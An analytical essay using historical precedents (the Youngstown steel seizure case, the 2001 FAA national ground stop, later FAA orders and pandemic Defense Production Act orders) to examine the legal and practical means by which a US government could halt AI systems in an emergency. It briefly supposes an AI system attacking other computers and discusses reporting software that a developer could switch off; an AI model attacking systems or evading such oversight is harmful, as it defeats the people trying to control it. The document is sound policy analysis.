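The steelworkers' contracts expired on December 31, 1951. Truman had referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, the federal agency that oversaw wage controls during the Korean War, and the union postponed its strike while the Board considered it. On March 20 the Board recommended terms that the union accepted and the companies rejected. The companies wanted a large price increase, which Truman thought would wreck his program to control inflation. The union set a strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

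A few hours before that deadline, Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer appointed the companies' presidents as operating managers. The order also let him set the terms of employment, so the companies had reason to fear that he would grant the raise they had refused.

Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again on April 21 to say that Congress could reject it. Congress did nothing. The companies, meanwhile, had gone to court.

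Assistant Attorney General Holmes Baldridge, the government's lawyer, told Judge David Pine that the seizure rested on the president's inherent executive powers, not on any statute, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The government also filed sworn statements about the danger of a stoppage. Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett said military goods were taking 84 percent of the country's output of certain alloy steels, and a stoppage would immediately cut weapons production. The companies did not contradict this evidence.

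On April 30 Pine ruled against the government and ordered Sawyer to give up the mills. An appeals court suspended the order the same day, so the government kept control while the Supreme Court considered the case. The justices heard argument on May 12 and 13 and ruled against Truman on June 2, by six votes to three.

### What the majority agreed on

Justice Hugo Black first found that no statute authorized the seizure. Two statutes allowed seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle strikes.

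Black then rejected the constitutional arguments. The president's command of the armed forces gave him broad authority where fighting was going on, but did not let him take over factories at home to prevent a strike. His duty to see that the laws are "faithfully executed" did not make him a lawmaker. Black thought Truman's order looked like a statute, since it explained why a policy was needed, set the policy and authorized an official to issue regulations. He gave little weight to earlier presidents' seizures, because Congress could not lose its lawmaking power through their actions.

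Justice William O. Douglas reasoned that only Congress could authorize a seizure or ratify one afterwards, because only Congress can raise the money to compensate owners. His argument would not cover an order to shut down AI systems if courts treated the order like the gold mine closure, for which the government owed nothing. Black's objection would still apply, since it did not depend on compensation.

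According to Fisher's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, only Black and Douglas insisted that a president must have specific authority for any seizure. Justice Tom Clark believed that the Constitution gives the president extensive power in a grave emergency, but that the president must follow any procedure Congress has laid down for it. Justice Harold Burton did not decide what a president could do when an invasion or attack was imminent. Frankfurter left open whether a president could order a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it.

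Counting the three dissenters, seven justices therefore left some room for a president to act without a statute. A president who wanted to halt an AI system in an extreme emergency could draw on these opinions. He would have a better case if his order expired within days and he asked Congress for a vote at once.

### Jackson's three categories

Justice Robert Jackson thought a president's power depends heavily on what Congress has done. If Congress has authorized an action, the president has his own constitutional powers and all those Congress can delegate to him, and courts will strongly presume the action is lawful. Wilson's railroad seizure under the 1916 statute is an example.

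If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called "a zone of twilight". The result is likely to depend more on the circumstances than on legal theory. The 1941 seizure of North American Aviation is a plausible example, because no statute covered it.

Jackson had defended that seizure as attorney general, and the government now cited it against him. He answered that the company had binding defense contracts, that its owners had all but consented, and that the strikers were violating their own union's agreement. He also thought the seizure carried out congressional policy, which would make it more like Wilson's. He wrote that, in any case, his "earlier partisan advocacy" should not bind him as a judge.

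A president who acts against the will of Congress has the least power. He can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus whatever powers Congress has over the subject. To uphold him, a court would have to find that Congress could not control the matter. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category because Congress had provided other procedures and Truman had not used the seizure or injunction powers they included.

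The 1944 seizure of Montgomery Ward's stores arguably belongs in the same category, if Congress had deliberately limited the War Labor Disputes Act to businesses that produced goods. Clark cited a clearer example, a Supreme Court case from 1804. Congress had authorized the capture of American ships sailing to French ports, but the Navy, on the president's instructions, had captured the *Flying Fish* as it sailed from one. The Court held the capture unlawful.

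Under Jackson's scheme, a failed AI bill could leave a president worse off than no bill. Suppose Congress considered a shutdown power, voted it down and adopted a milder procedure, as it did with strikes in 1947. A president who ordered a shutdown anyway would be in much the same position as Truman. If the bill died in committee, that would be much weaker evidence of what Congress wanted.

### Frankfurter's list and the dissent

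Frankfurter attached a table of seizure statutes to his opinion. Congress had authorized seizures at least sixteen times since 1916, each time with limits. Some statutes applied only in wartime or to companies that refused government orders. Others required the government to return a plant within sixty days of restoring its production. Most also set detailed rules for compensation. Frankfurter took this as evidence that Congress considered seizure too drastic a power to leave to implication.

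He also counted the seizures themselves. Wilson had claimed statutory authority for all eleven of his seizures of industrial facilities. President Franklin Roosevelt had made twelve seizures before the War Labor Disputes Act passed in June 1943, but most of them differed from Truman's:

comparable seizures = 12 − 3 (authorized by statute) − 6 (after Congress declared war) = 3

All three seizures took place between June and December 1941. The government had relied on a 1915 decision that upheld President William Howard Taft's withdrawal of public oil lands from sale. In that case, presidents had withdrawn public land 252 times over 80 years without Congress objecting. Frankfurter thought three seizures in six months could not establish a similar custom.

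Chief Justice Fred Vinson, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, dissented, arguing that presidents had often acted first in an emergency and Congress had approved later. President Abraham Lincoln seized railroad and telegraph lines leading to Washington in 1861 without a statute. When Congress passed one the next year, its sponsors said it only confirmed a power he already had. Vinson argued that Truman had likewise acted first, to preserve the military programs Congress had voted for until it could decide what to do, and had promised to obey its decision. He thought the majority would reduce the president to a "messenger-boy" who could only ask Congress for help while a disaster unfolded.

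Vinson's argument is most persuasive when waiting for Congress would cause irreparable harm. His account of past practice is weaker, because many of his examples did not involve taking over a business, and Lincoln had acted during an armed rebellion. Vinson also had to treat Congress's silence in April 1952 as permission, although Congress had refused to grant a general seizure power five years earlier.

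### The statutes Truman did not use

Truman could have started the Taft–Hartley procedure, but Vinson pointed out that the union had already postponed its strike for 99 days, longer than the 80 days available under the act's injunction. An injunction would also have restrained the union, which had accepted the Board's terms, and not the companies, which had refused them. These were sensible reasons to prefer seizure, but they did not give Truman the power to order it.

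The Selective Service Act of 1948, the peacetime draft law, offered a faster route. Section 18 let the president place compulsory orders for military goods and immediately seize a plant that "refuses or fails" to fill them. Earlier laws had covered only refusal, but a strike could keep a plant from filling an order even if its owner wanted to. Clark noted that the government never explained why it had not ordered military steel from the mills. The procedure could have been quick, since in September 1918 the War Department had served a compulsory order on a Pennsylvania enameling company and seized its plant the same day.

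The government could also have gone to court under the Defense Production Act of 1950 to condemn the mills, acquiring either ownership or temporary use of them. Its lawyers called that procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". They were probably right, but the procedure still counted against Truman because it showed that Congress had chosen how the government should acquire property. If Congress writes a shutdown procedure for AI that takes months, a president facing an emergency may be tempted to ignore it, and courts could treat the procedure as a reason to rule against him.

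### The strike

Truman complied immediately and ordered Sawyer to return the mills. About 560,000 steelworkers then struck for 53 days. On June 10 Truman asked Congress for authority to seize the mills. Congress refused and urged him to seek a Taft–Hartley injunction, which he would not do. The strike ended on July 24 on roughly the terms the union had proposed four months earlier.

Historians disagree about whether the strike caused a serious shortage of steel for the war. Truman's decision to let it continue without an injunction suggests that the country could manage for longer than his officials had told the courts. But ammunition plants could have run for a while on steel they already had, so the worst effects might have appeared only later. If a court overturned an AI halt and no disaster followed within weeks, people would probably disagree in the same way about whether officials had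 exaggerated the danger.

### What remains in the statute book

The "Authority to requisition" title of the *Defense Production Act of 1950* covered materials, property and facilities needed for national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. Congress added condemnation to the title in 1951. It let the title lapse on June 30, 1953, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explained in testimony to Congress, but the act's priority and allocation powers remain in force.

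A 1940 act let the president requisition military materials whose export the government had prohibited or restricted, but the U.S. Code (2000) lists it as terminated. The United States now restricts exports of advanced AI chips, so a similar law today might let a president take chips that their owners could not ship abroad.

The seizure powers that remain are narrow. Section 18 of the draft law is still in force, but it applies only when a company fails to deliver goods the government has ordered for military or atomic energy purposes. It would be little use against a company producing too much of something dangerous. The president can still take over transportation systems in wartime, under the successor to the 1916 act. During a proclaimed national emergency, the government can requisition American-owned ships. It can also occupy federally licensed hydroelectric projects if the president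 decides that national safety requires it. The powers over radio and wire facilities in Section 706 of the Communications Act also survive.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has the provision closest to a power to halt AI. If Congress declares a war or national emergency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend licenses, enter plants and recover nuclear material, and the owners receive just compensation. Congress could give a regulator similar powers over licensed AI data centers. However, inspectors could be less certain of recovering every copy of a model's weights than of recovering uranium.

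## The national ground stop of September 2001

On the morning of September 11, 2001, after hijackers had flown three airliners into buildings, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land. The manager who gave the order was on his first day in the job. The FAA runs the country's air traffic control, so it could stop flights without taking over any airline. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident, most within about an hour.

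### From New York to the whole country

The FAA divided the country's airspace among 22 regional control centers. The second hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center at 9:03 a.m. About two minutes later the New York center declared "ATC zero", which meant that no aircraft could take off from, land in or cross its airspace. The Boston center was stopping departures at the same time. Mike McCormick, who managed the New York center, recalled in ABC News' *Watching Sept. 11 on a Flight Screen* that clearing the skies was both the hardest and the easiest decision to make. Before any national order, the two airlines that had lost planes stopped their own departures nationwide, American between 9:05 and 9:10 and United soon after.

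By 9:25 the FAA had lost track of a third airliner, American 77. A manager at its Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, which oversees air traffic across the country, asked headquarters whether it wanted a nationwide ground stop, which keeps planes from taking off. The 9/11 Commission found that the Command Center ordered one while executives at headquarters were still discussing it. According to the trade publication AIN (2007), FAA Administrator Jane Garvey gave a verbal order at 9:26 and signed a written version three minutes later.

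American 77 hit the Pentagon at 9:37. Staff at the Command Center learned of the crash from the news at 9:42, according to the 9/11 Commission, and the national operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered all FAA facilities to land every aircraft at the nearest airport. Because the ground stop was already in force, controllers could land planes without fitting in new departures.

Officials first estimated that 4,300 planes had been in the air, Garvey told Congress 4,873, and the FAA later gave 4,546. Secretary of Transportation Norman Mineta said that 700 flights landed within minutes and another 2,800 within the next 50 minutes, which would be more than three-quarters of the FAA's later count. According to FAA records described in *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), the airspace was clear of commercial and private flights at 12:16 p.m., about two and a half hours after the order to land.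 A chronology from AIN (2007) puts the last civilian landing at 2:07 p.m., still less than five hours after the order.

Flights from overseas were harder to handle because many were already crossing the ocean. The FAA sent 120 of them to Canada and the rest turned back, according to AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001), though later Canadian counts put the number of diversions above 200. Canada closed its airspace within about an hour of the American ground stop, but its controllers still landed the diverted planes along with domestic traffic. Gander, a Newfoundland town of about 10,000 people, took in 38 airliners.

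The United States therefore needed Canada's help to finish the shutdown, and Canada accepted the planes to get them on the ground. An order to halt AI systems might also send work abroad, but a country that accepted a halted developer's computations would be letting them continue.

### Who gave the order

Several officials have claimed the decision or received credit for it. Mineta testified at the 9/11 Commission's *Public Hearing* (2003) that he gave the FAA "the final order" at about 9:45, by telephone from a bunker under the White House. In the Washington Post's account, Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy administrator, told Mineta that pilots were landing at their own discretion, and Mineta swore and told him to get the planes down. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser, wrote that he had prompted the order by asking Garvey how long it would take to land all the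 planes.

Green (2002), in *How Bob Woodward made Norman Mineta a false hero*, credited Belger with grounding flights 15 minutes before Mineta heard of the attacks. The order to land can't have come that early, because Mineta knew of the first crash shortly after 8:45. But Green also quoted Don Phillips, a Washington Post reporter, who had been told that local FAA officials acted first, and that the Command Center and headquarters agreed to extend their action to the whole country and asked Mineta for permission afterwards.

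Phillips's version is closer to what the Commission found. Three former Commission staff members, Farmer, Azzarello and Kara (2008), wrote in *Real Heroes, Fake Stories* that Sliney issued the order on his own initiative after hearing about the attack on the Pentagon. They remarked that when something went well that morning, "an amazing number of people took credit". Mineta may well have given an order too, but by his own estimate it came a few minutes after Sliney's. The Department of Transportation still credits Mineta with grounding the flights.

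Sliney shared credit for the order to land. He told the 9/11 Commission (2004) that it came out of advice from the supervisors and specialists around him, who were "searching for something more to do". A participant interviewed by Deseret News (2025) also remembered a joint decision, with Sliney giving the order "on all of our behalf".

Commissioner Slade Gorton suggested to Sliney that he had not really had the authority to give the two national orders. Sliney answered that he believed he did, because he was responsible for the safe and efficient operation of the national airspace. Belger agreed. FAA managers order small ground stops every day, and Sliney described the national one as "a matter of scope, not of unfamiliarity with the remedy". He said nobody had criticized him directly for either decision.

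Requests that had to go up to headquarters, which Commissioner John Lehman called a "black hole", fared much worse. The Boston center asked for a nationwide warning to pilots to secure their cockpits, but the Commission found no evidence that the Command Center ever sent one. When the Command Center suggested that someone decide whether to ask for military help with United 93, the fourth hijacked plane, an official at headquarters replied that everybody had just left the room. Nobody at headquarters made the request before the plane crashed.

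Uncertainty about authority could still cause delay years later. Shortly before he testified in June 2004, Sliney was managing radar control for the New York area when an unidentified aircraft approached the city. Military officers asked whether he was requesting that they intervene, and he did not know whether he was allowed to. The plane, which turned out to be on a photography flight, had passed Manhattan by the time he got an answer several minutes later.

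The same problem could arise with AI. If an AI system began attacking other computers, the engineer or official watching it might have only minutes to act, and a cabinet secretary would first have to understand what was happening. A law that named who could order a brief halt, and protected them if they were wrong, would avoid much of this delay. People who had practiced smaller shutdowns would also be more likely to carry out a large one without mistakes.

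### Why the sky emptied so quickly

Airline pilots normally fly on instrument flight plans, under the instructions of one controller at a time, and each controller passes the plane to the next as it crosses the country. To reach 4,500 pilots, Sliney therefore only had to tell the regional centers, which told their controllers, who each spoke to the planes already on their frequency. *For air traffic controllers, a historic achievement* (Levin, 2002) compared the task to handling violent weather over the entire country at once. Controllers knew how to reroute planes around a storm, but they had never had to do it everywhere simultaneously.

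Pilots also had strong reasons to comply. They needed federal licenses to work, their employers wanted the planes on the ground, and nobody knew which plane the hijackers might take next. The country had about 460 airports with control towers and more than 15,000 without, so there was usually somewhere to land. Every plane would also have run out of fuel within hours, so the order mostly changed where and when planes landed, whereas an AI training run can continue for months if nobody stops it.

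Controllers could see on radar which planes were still flying. Each aircraft above 10,000 feet had to carry a transponder, which transmits the plane's identity and altitude. With the sky almost empty, anyone who ignored the order would have been easy to spot.

The hijackers had shown the limits of this system earlier that morning by switching off the transponders on three of the four planes, which left controllers to look for plain radar echoes that gave neither identity nor altitude. American 77 flew east toward Washington undetected for 36 minutes, partly because managers were searching to the west, along its planned route. At the 2004 hearing, the Commission's chairman, Thomas Kean, asked why a device so important to safety had an off switch in the cockpit, and Sliney had no good answer.

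Software that reported what an AI company's chips were doing would have the same weakness if the company could turn it off. Most developers would probably leave it on, as most pilots did. But radar could detect a plane that sent no transponder signal, and a regulator would need a comparable way to find a data center that had stopped reporting, such as monitoring electricity use.

The order to land may or may not have prevented further attacks, and Mineta told the Commission that the evidence was speculative at best. Few people objected to the shutdown on that ground, because three crashes had already shown the danger. An AI halt ordered before any disaster would be harder to defend, because a halt that prevented one would look much like an unnecessary halt.

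### Airspace law and the wartime plan

The FAA had much firmer legal ground than Truman did when he seized the steel mills. Congress declared in the 1920s that the United States has "complete and exclusive national sovereignty in the air space" over the country, as the Supreme Court noted in *United States v. Causby* (1946). Citizens have a public right to travel through navigable airspace, at or above the safe altitudes set by federal regulators, but they do not own it. Federal law also lets the FAA administrator issue orders immediately, with or without notice, in an emergency that affects the safety of air commerce. Airlines were flying again within days, so a court would have had little time to block the order even if someone had asked.

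No comparable statute gives the federal government sovereignty over computing. A company that trains a model on its own chips in its own building is using only private property. Congress could still regulate that activity, but a regulator could not withdraw access to a public resource, as the FAA did with the national airspace.

The government also had a wartime plan for clearing the airspace, called SCATANA (Security Control of Air Traffic and Air Navigation Aids). According to a Marine Corps order, the departments of defense and transportation had written it with the Federal Communications Commission. It gave the military control over who could fly in an air defense emergency. It also covered the radio beacons that pilots use to navigate, so that enemy bombers could not follow them.

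Officials never formally put the plan into effect, though what they did closely resembled its procedures. AIN reported that those running the FAA in 2001 were probably unaware of the plan, and that they retrieved a copy from the agency's archives afterwards. The FAA told The Register (2001) that it had left the navigation aids switched on, which was sensible because thousands of pilots needed them to land.

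The military did use part of the SCATANA plan once the airspace had been cleared and officials had to decide who could fly. *Aviation Week* reported in *Command Cells Speed Airspace Reactivation* that General Ralph Eberhart's air defense command issued a one-sentence directive that SCATANA was "not implemented", but that its priority codes would apply to requests for flight approval.

FAA spokesmen first called the shutdown unprecedented. After AIN pointed out that the government had grounded civilian aircraft for defense exercises at least three times before, they called it the first "unplanned" one. Those exercises took place in the early 1960s, and presumably few of the participants still worked at the FAA by 2001. A written plan for halting AI systems would be little use if the officials on duty had never read it. The controllers did well in 2001 because the emergency resembled their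 everyday work, which may not be true for AI regulators.

### Reopening in stages

During the shutdown, the Command Center approved some military, police and medical flights. It gave each one its own transponder code so that controllers could tell approved flights from intruders. To get a code, an operator had to supply the type of aircraft, the reason for the flight, the route and times, and the names and Social Security numbers of everyone on board. A halt of AI systems would need similar exceptions, for instance for models that hospitals or power companies depend on.

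On September 12 the FAA let diverted flights continue to their original destinations, and on September 13 it reopened the airspace to airlines. Carriers had to search their planes before flying again, airports had to stop curbside baggage check-in, and passengers could no longer bring knives on board. According to the FAA's chronology, as quoted by 911plus, crop dusters were allowed to fly again at 12:15 p.m. on September 14 and some private planes at 4:00 p.m. The private pilots had to fly on instruments, under a controller's supervision, and stay at least 25 nautical miles from Kennedy airport in New York and Reagan National in Washington.

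Pilots who flew by sight, without a controller's instructions, generally had to wait longer. Reagan National, a few miles from the White House, reopened to airlines on October 4 but not to private aircraft until 2005. As with the banks in 1933, the government let the operators it could vouch for return first, but in 2001 it also considered what each aircraft could hit.

The slow return of small planes shows that temporary restrictions can last when they affect few people. Airlines had millions of customers and were losing money every day, so officials had good reason to let them fly again quickly. Private pilots around Washington had much less influence, and no official wanted responsibility for allowing a flight that ended in an attack. After a general halt to AI, large developers might likewise negotiate permission to resume work within weeks, while small companies and university researchers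 waited for years.

### The airlines' compensation

Eleven days after the attacks, President George W. Bush signed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act. It gave the airlines $5 billion in grants and authorized up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The grants covered losses from the ground stop and further losses from the attacks through the end of 2001, including lost business from the many passengers who were now afraid to fly.

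Congress divided $4.5 billion of the grants among passenger airlines according to their size, measured in available seat miles (one seat flown one mile) in August 2001:

airline's maximum grant = $4.5 billion × (its seat miles ÷ all passenger airlines' seat miles)

An airline received this amount or its actual losses, whichever was smaller. The other $500 million went to cargo carriers under a similar formula. The method was quick because the government already had the figures. Unlike the railroads' rent in 1918, the payments did not depend on past profits. An AI company that was growing fast but losing money would therefore do better under a formula like this, based on computing capacity instead of seats.

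The act also limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to the amount of their insurance. Lawsuits over thousands of deaths could otherwise have bankrupted American and United. In exchange, Congress created a fund for the injured and the families of the dead. Those who accepted payment gave up most of their rights to sue. The fund paid out about $7 billion.

Congress probably acted so fast because almost everybody saw the airlines as victims. They had obeyed the order immediately, they employed hundreds of thousands of people, and the country needed them to keep flying. Critics still complained that the government was rescuing airlines that had been in financial trouble before September. An AI developer would have a weaker claim to sympathy if its own model were the reason for the halt. Legislators would be more willing to help businesses that had relied on the model.

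### The heliport that stayed closed

Air Pegasus ran a heliport on South Capitol Street in Washington. Its 1992 lease was for more than eighteen years and allowed no other use of the land, according to the Court of Federal Claims (2004). From September 12, 2001, the FAA barred all helicopters from taking off or landing there. The company gave up its lease a year later, with eight years left, and sued for compensation.

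Air Pegasus lost in both courts. In the Federal Circuit's *Air Pegasus of D.C., Inc. v. United States* (2005), Judge Alvin Schall wrote for the majority that the company had no property interest in the navigable airspace above its heliport. According to a summary by the law firm Shackelford, the company also did not own or operate the helicopters the government had restricted, so it could not claim compensation for a taking of somebody else's property. Judge Pauline Newman dissented.

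The farmer in *Causby* had been more successful. Military planes flew so low over his land that he could no longer use it as a chicken farm, and the Supreme Court agreed that the government had taken an interest in the land. Air Pegasus also lost the only permitted use of its site, but because the government kept aircraft away. The economic difference between the two seems small, and Justice Harlan had raised a similar objection over the gold mine closures. The legal difference was that the flights had invaded the farmer's property.

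The airlines, too, had no right to compensation for losing access to the airspace, so their grants were a political decision. Congress set aside up to $17 million for small aviation businesses around Washington, including those at the South Capitol Street heliport, but only several years after the closure.

An AI developer would be in a stronger position than Air Pegasus because it owns its model weights and often its computers. A company that sells a product built on another firm's hosted model would be more like Air Pegasus. It could lose its whole business if the government shut off the model, but a court might well find that the order was directed at someone else's property. Many more businesses depend on the large AI models than depended on one heliport, so Congress would face much more pressure to compensate them.

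### Narrower orders in 2019 and 2025

The FAA has since used emergency orders to stop particular kinds of flying. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. Regulators in China, Europe and elsewhere grounded the plane, while the FAA said on March 12, 2019, that it had no basis for doing so. The next day, the FAA barred the plane from US airspace, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site in Ethiopia.

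The grounding of Boeing's MAX lasted twenty months, until the FAA approved changes to the plane's flight control software and to pilot training. Airlines could easily comply because they had other planes to fly. The order did not stop Boeing from building the MAX, which it continued to do until January 2020 even though it could not deliver the planes. A government could similarly bar the use of one AI model until its developer fixed a fault, while leaving other models in service. Such an order would not necessarily stop the developer from training its next model.

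The FAA delayed the grounding because it was slow to accept that the plane's design might be at fault. It had certified the plane, relying heavily on Boeing's own engineers to do so. An AI regulator could be similarly reluctant to halt a model it had approved.

In November 2025, during a long shutdown of the federal government, many air traffic controllers who had been working without pay were calling in sick. The FAA ordered airlines to cut domestic flights at 40 busy airports by 4 percent from November 7, with the cut due to rise to 10 percent a week later. Airlines could choose which flights to cancel, but the FAA threatened fines of up to $75,000 for each flight over the limit. As controllers returned to work, the FAA held the cut at 6 percent, then lowered it to 3 percent, and ended the order on November 17.

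Compliance was less certain than in 2001. When the FAA lifted the order, it said it was aware of reports that some airlines had not made the required cuts and was considering how to respond. When all flights are banned, any plane in the air is an obvious violation, but officials have to check an airline's schedule to learn whether it cancelled 3 percent of its flights or only 2. Airlines also had a commercial reason to disobey that they lacked in 2001, since a carrier that flew more than its share could take passengers from its rivals. For both reasons, a partial limit on AI computing, such as a 10 percent cut in each company's training, would be harder to police than a complete stop.

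## Defense Production Act orders in the COVID-19 pandemic

In the spring of 2020, President Donald Trump used the Defense Production Act to get companies to make more respirators, ventilators and other medical supplies. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he said the act and other national security laws already let the government rein in threats from AI. Experts warned that nobody had tested these laws against the most advanced models. The pandemic orders give some idea of what the act can do, although officials mostly used it to get things made.

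### The act in 2020

The president can issue priority orders under the act for whatever he considers necessary for the national defense. Congress had widened the definition of national defense to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a pandemic qualified. The armed forces attach priority ratings to roughly 300,000 orders a year, and few attract attention. Civilian agencies had also used the act to keep natural gas flowing to California utilities during an energy crisis and to send food and bottled water to Puerto Rico after a hurricane in 2017, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

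The priority power does not cover employment contracts, so the government cannot use it to make staff stay at a company it has ordered to do a job. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may refuse a rated order if it does not supply the product or if the buyer will not accept its usual terms of sale.

The act's allocation power also lets the president decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions, if he thinks the national defense requires it. Before he uses either power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government has no other way to meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Officials had hardly used allocation since the Cold War.

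The act also forbids people to hoard materials that the president has designated as scarce, or to stockpile them for resale above market prices. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a list of such materials in March 2020. Soon afterwards the FBI found that an alleged hoarder had about 192,000 N95 respirators, masks that filter out most airborne particles. HHS ordered him to hand them over, said it would pay their pre-pandemic value, and sent them to hospitals in New York and New Jersey.

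Anyone who willfully breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A large company could easily afford the fine, but the government can also ask a federal judge for an injunction, and a company that disobeyed it would risk a contempt fine like the one imposed on the coal miners' union.

Another part of the act lets the government pay for new production through loans, purchases and advance commitments to buy. Congress added $1 billion for this in March 2020. The act's requisition title had lapsed long before, so Trump could not simply take over a ventilator factory.

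Section 707 of the act protects a company from damages and penalties for obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This could matter a great deal in an AI halt, because a developer that shut off a hosted model would break its contracts with thousands of customers. But the section does not oblige the government to reimburse a company that pays anyway. Chemical companies that made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military in the 1960s later joined a $180 million settlement with veterans. Two of them asked the government to cover their costs, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996).

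### General Motors and the ventilators

General Motors closed its North American car plants in March 2020 because of the virus. It was already working with Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker in Washington State, and on March 27 the two companies announced that they would build ventilators at a GM electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. The same day, Trump directed HHS to make GM accept and prioritize a ventilator contract. He said that negotiations had been productive but that GM was "wasting time". The government and GM had been arguing over the price, how many ventilators GM could deliver, and how soon.

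HHS announced the contract on April 8. GM would deliver 30,000 ventilators by the end of August for $489.4 million:

price per ventilator = $489,400,000 ÷ 30,000 ≈ $16,313

The first 6,132 were due by June 1. GM shipped its first machines in mid-April and finished the whole order on time.

How much Trump's order contributed is hard to tell. GM and Ventec had begun finding parts before he issued it, and GM had idle workers and good reason to want the publicity. The order may have ended the haggling sooner. The Commerce Department's rules let a company refuse an order for something it does not sell, and GM had never supplied ventilators, but GM did not want to refuse, so both sides avoided an awkward legal question.

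Most of the ventilators turned out not to be needed. In March the governor of New York had asked for 30,000, but by the middle of April his state was lending machines to its neighbors. Doctors also became more cautious about putting patients on ventilators. At the end of August HHS canceled the rest of a contract with another manufacturer, Philips, which had delivered 12,300 of the 43,000 machines it had agreed to make. By then the national stockpile held almost 120,000. Ordering too many was a reasonable mistake when officials feared that patients would die for lack of a machine, and the cost was mainly money. If a government halted AI systems and later found that the danger was smaller than it had feared, it would also have wasted money, but most of the loss would have fallen on the companies and their customers.

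### 3M and the respirators

3M was making about 35 million N95 respirators a month in the United States and many more abroad. On April 2, 2020, Trump told the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to use the act to buy as many respirators from 3M as the agency thought appropriate. He also attacked the company on Twitter, saying it would have "a big price to pay".

3M said the next day that it was already giving FEMA's orders priority. It objected to a separate request to stop sending American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. Health workers there depended on 3M, and the company warned that other countries would probably retaliate by keeping their own respirators, leaving the United States with fewer than before. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, pointed out that medical goods and nurses also crossed the border from Canada into the United States.

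The government and 3M settled on April 6. 3M agreed to import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mostly from its factories in China, and could keep exporting to Canada and Latin America. The government probably got far more respirators by bargaining than it would have from an export ban. 3M had bargaining power because the government needed its foreign factories, where an American order would have been hard to enforce. An AI developer with data centers abroad might have similar power if the government wanted its help, but less if the government only wanted it to stop.

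FEMA still restricted exports. Under a rule that took effect on April 7, nobody could export certain respirators, surgical masks or medical gloves without its approval. Customs officers held shipments at the border while FEMA decided whether to allow the export, return the goods for domestic use or buy them. Manufacturers with long-standing foreign customers were exempt if they had sold at least 80 percent of their US production of the item in the United States over the previous year. FEMA issued the rule partly under its allocation power and kept it in force until June 2021.

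The export rule came closest to a prohibition of all the pandemic orders under the act. It was fairly easy to enforce because physical goods have to pass through ports and airports, where customs officers already inspect cargo. A similar rule for AI model weights would be harder to enforce because they can be sent abroad over the internet.

### The meatpacking order

By late April 2020, outbreaks among workers had closed some of the country's largest slaughterhouses. Tyson Foods, one of the biggest meat companies, ran newspaper advertisements warning that the food supply chain was breaking. On April 28 Trump signed an executive order declaring that meat and poultry met the act's test for scarce and critical materials. Many newspapers reported that he had ordered the plants to stay open.

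President Trump's order gave the Secretary of Agriculture, Sonny Perdue, authority to use the act to keep meat plants running under federal health guidance, but did not itself require any plant to stay open. Perdue wrote to governors and meat companies on May 5, urging them to reopen closed plants and saying that he would consider further action if necessary. He never issued a binding order to any company. Plants reopened within weeks, mainly because their owners wanted to reopen them and local officials became less willing to oppose this.

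The meatpacking industry had helped write the order. ProPublica reported in September 2020 that its trade association had sent the Agriculture Department a draft about a week before Trump signed, and that parts of the final version closely resembled it. A House subcommittee investigating the government's pandemic response reported in 2022 that Tyson's lawyers had prepared the first draft. It also concluded that the companies' warnings of an imminent meat shortage had little basis.

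According to figures the subcommittee had earlier collected from the five largest meatpacking companies, at least 59,000 of their workers caught the virus in the first year of the pandemic and at least 269 died. These totals show how large a risk federal officials were encouraging the companies to take, but not how many infections the order caused, because they include people who fell ill before April 28 and some who caught the virus outside work.

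Families of workers who had died sued Tyson in state courts, and the company tried to move the cases to federal court under a law for people acting under a federal officer. In *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021), about a pork plant in Waterloo, Iowa, the workers had become ill before Trump signed the order, so Tyson relied heavily on earlier federal statements that food companies were critical infrastructure and had a special responsibility to keep working. The Eighth Circuit held that these statements had not put Tyson under federal direction. The Fifth Circuit reached the same result in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022), a Texas case, because the government had strongly encouraged the company to stay open but had never ordered it to. Both courts sent the lawsuits back to state court without deciding whether Tyson was to blame for the deaths.

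An AI company could face Tyson's difficulty if the White House phoned and asked it to halt. If it agreed without a written order, it probably couldn't use section 707 as a defense against customers who sued. Its lawyers would therefore have good reason to ask for an order even if its executives were happy to cooperate.

AI companies could also ask to be declared essential, as the meatpackers did. If a state tried to halt a model that the federal government had called critical to national defense, the developer would argue that federal policy overrode the state's order. The meatpacking order never properly tested that argument, because Agriculture Secretary Sonny Perdue issued no orders under it that a state could violate.

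### Vaccines and the drug that ran out

The government put priority ratings on its contracts with vaccine makers, which let the companies get ingredients, equipment and factory time before other customers. Catalent, which fills vials for many drugmakers, was due to produce Tepezza, a new treatment for a disease that can damage the eyes. In December 2020 Tepezza's owner, Horizon Therapeutics, announced a shortage because vaccine orders under the act had taken up Catalent's capacity. Patients could not get regular supplies again until the following spring.

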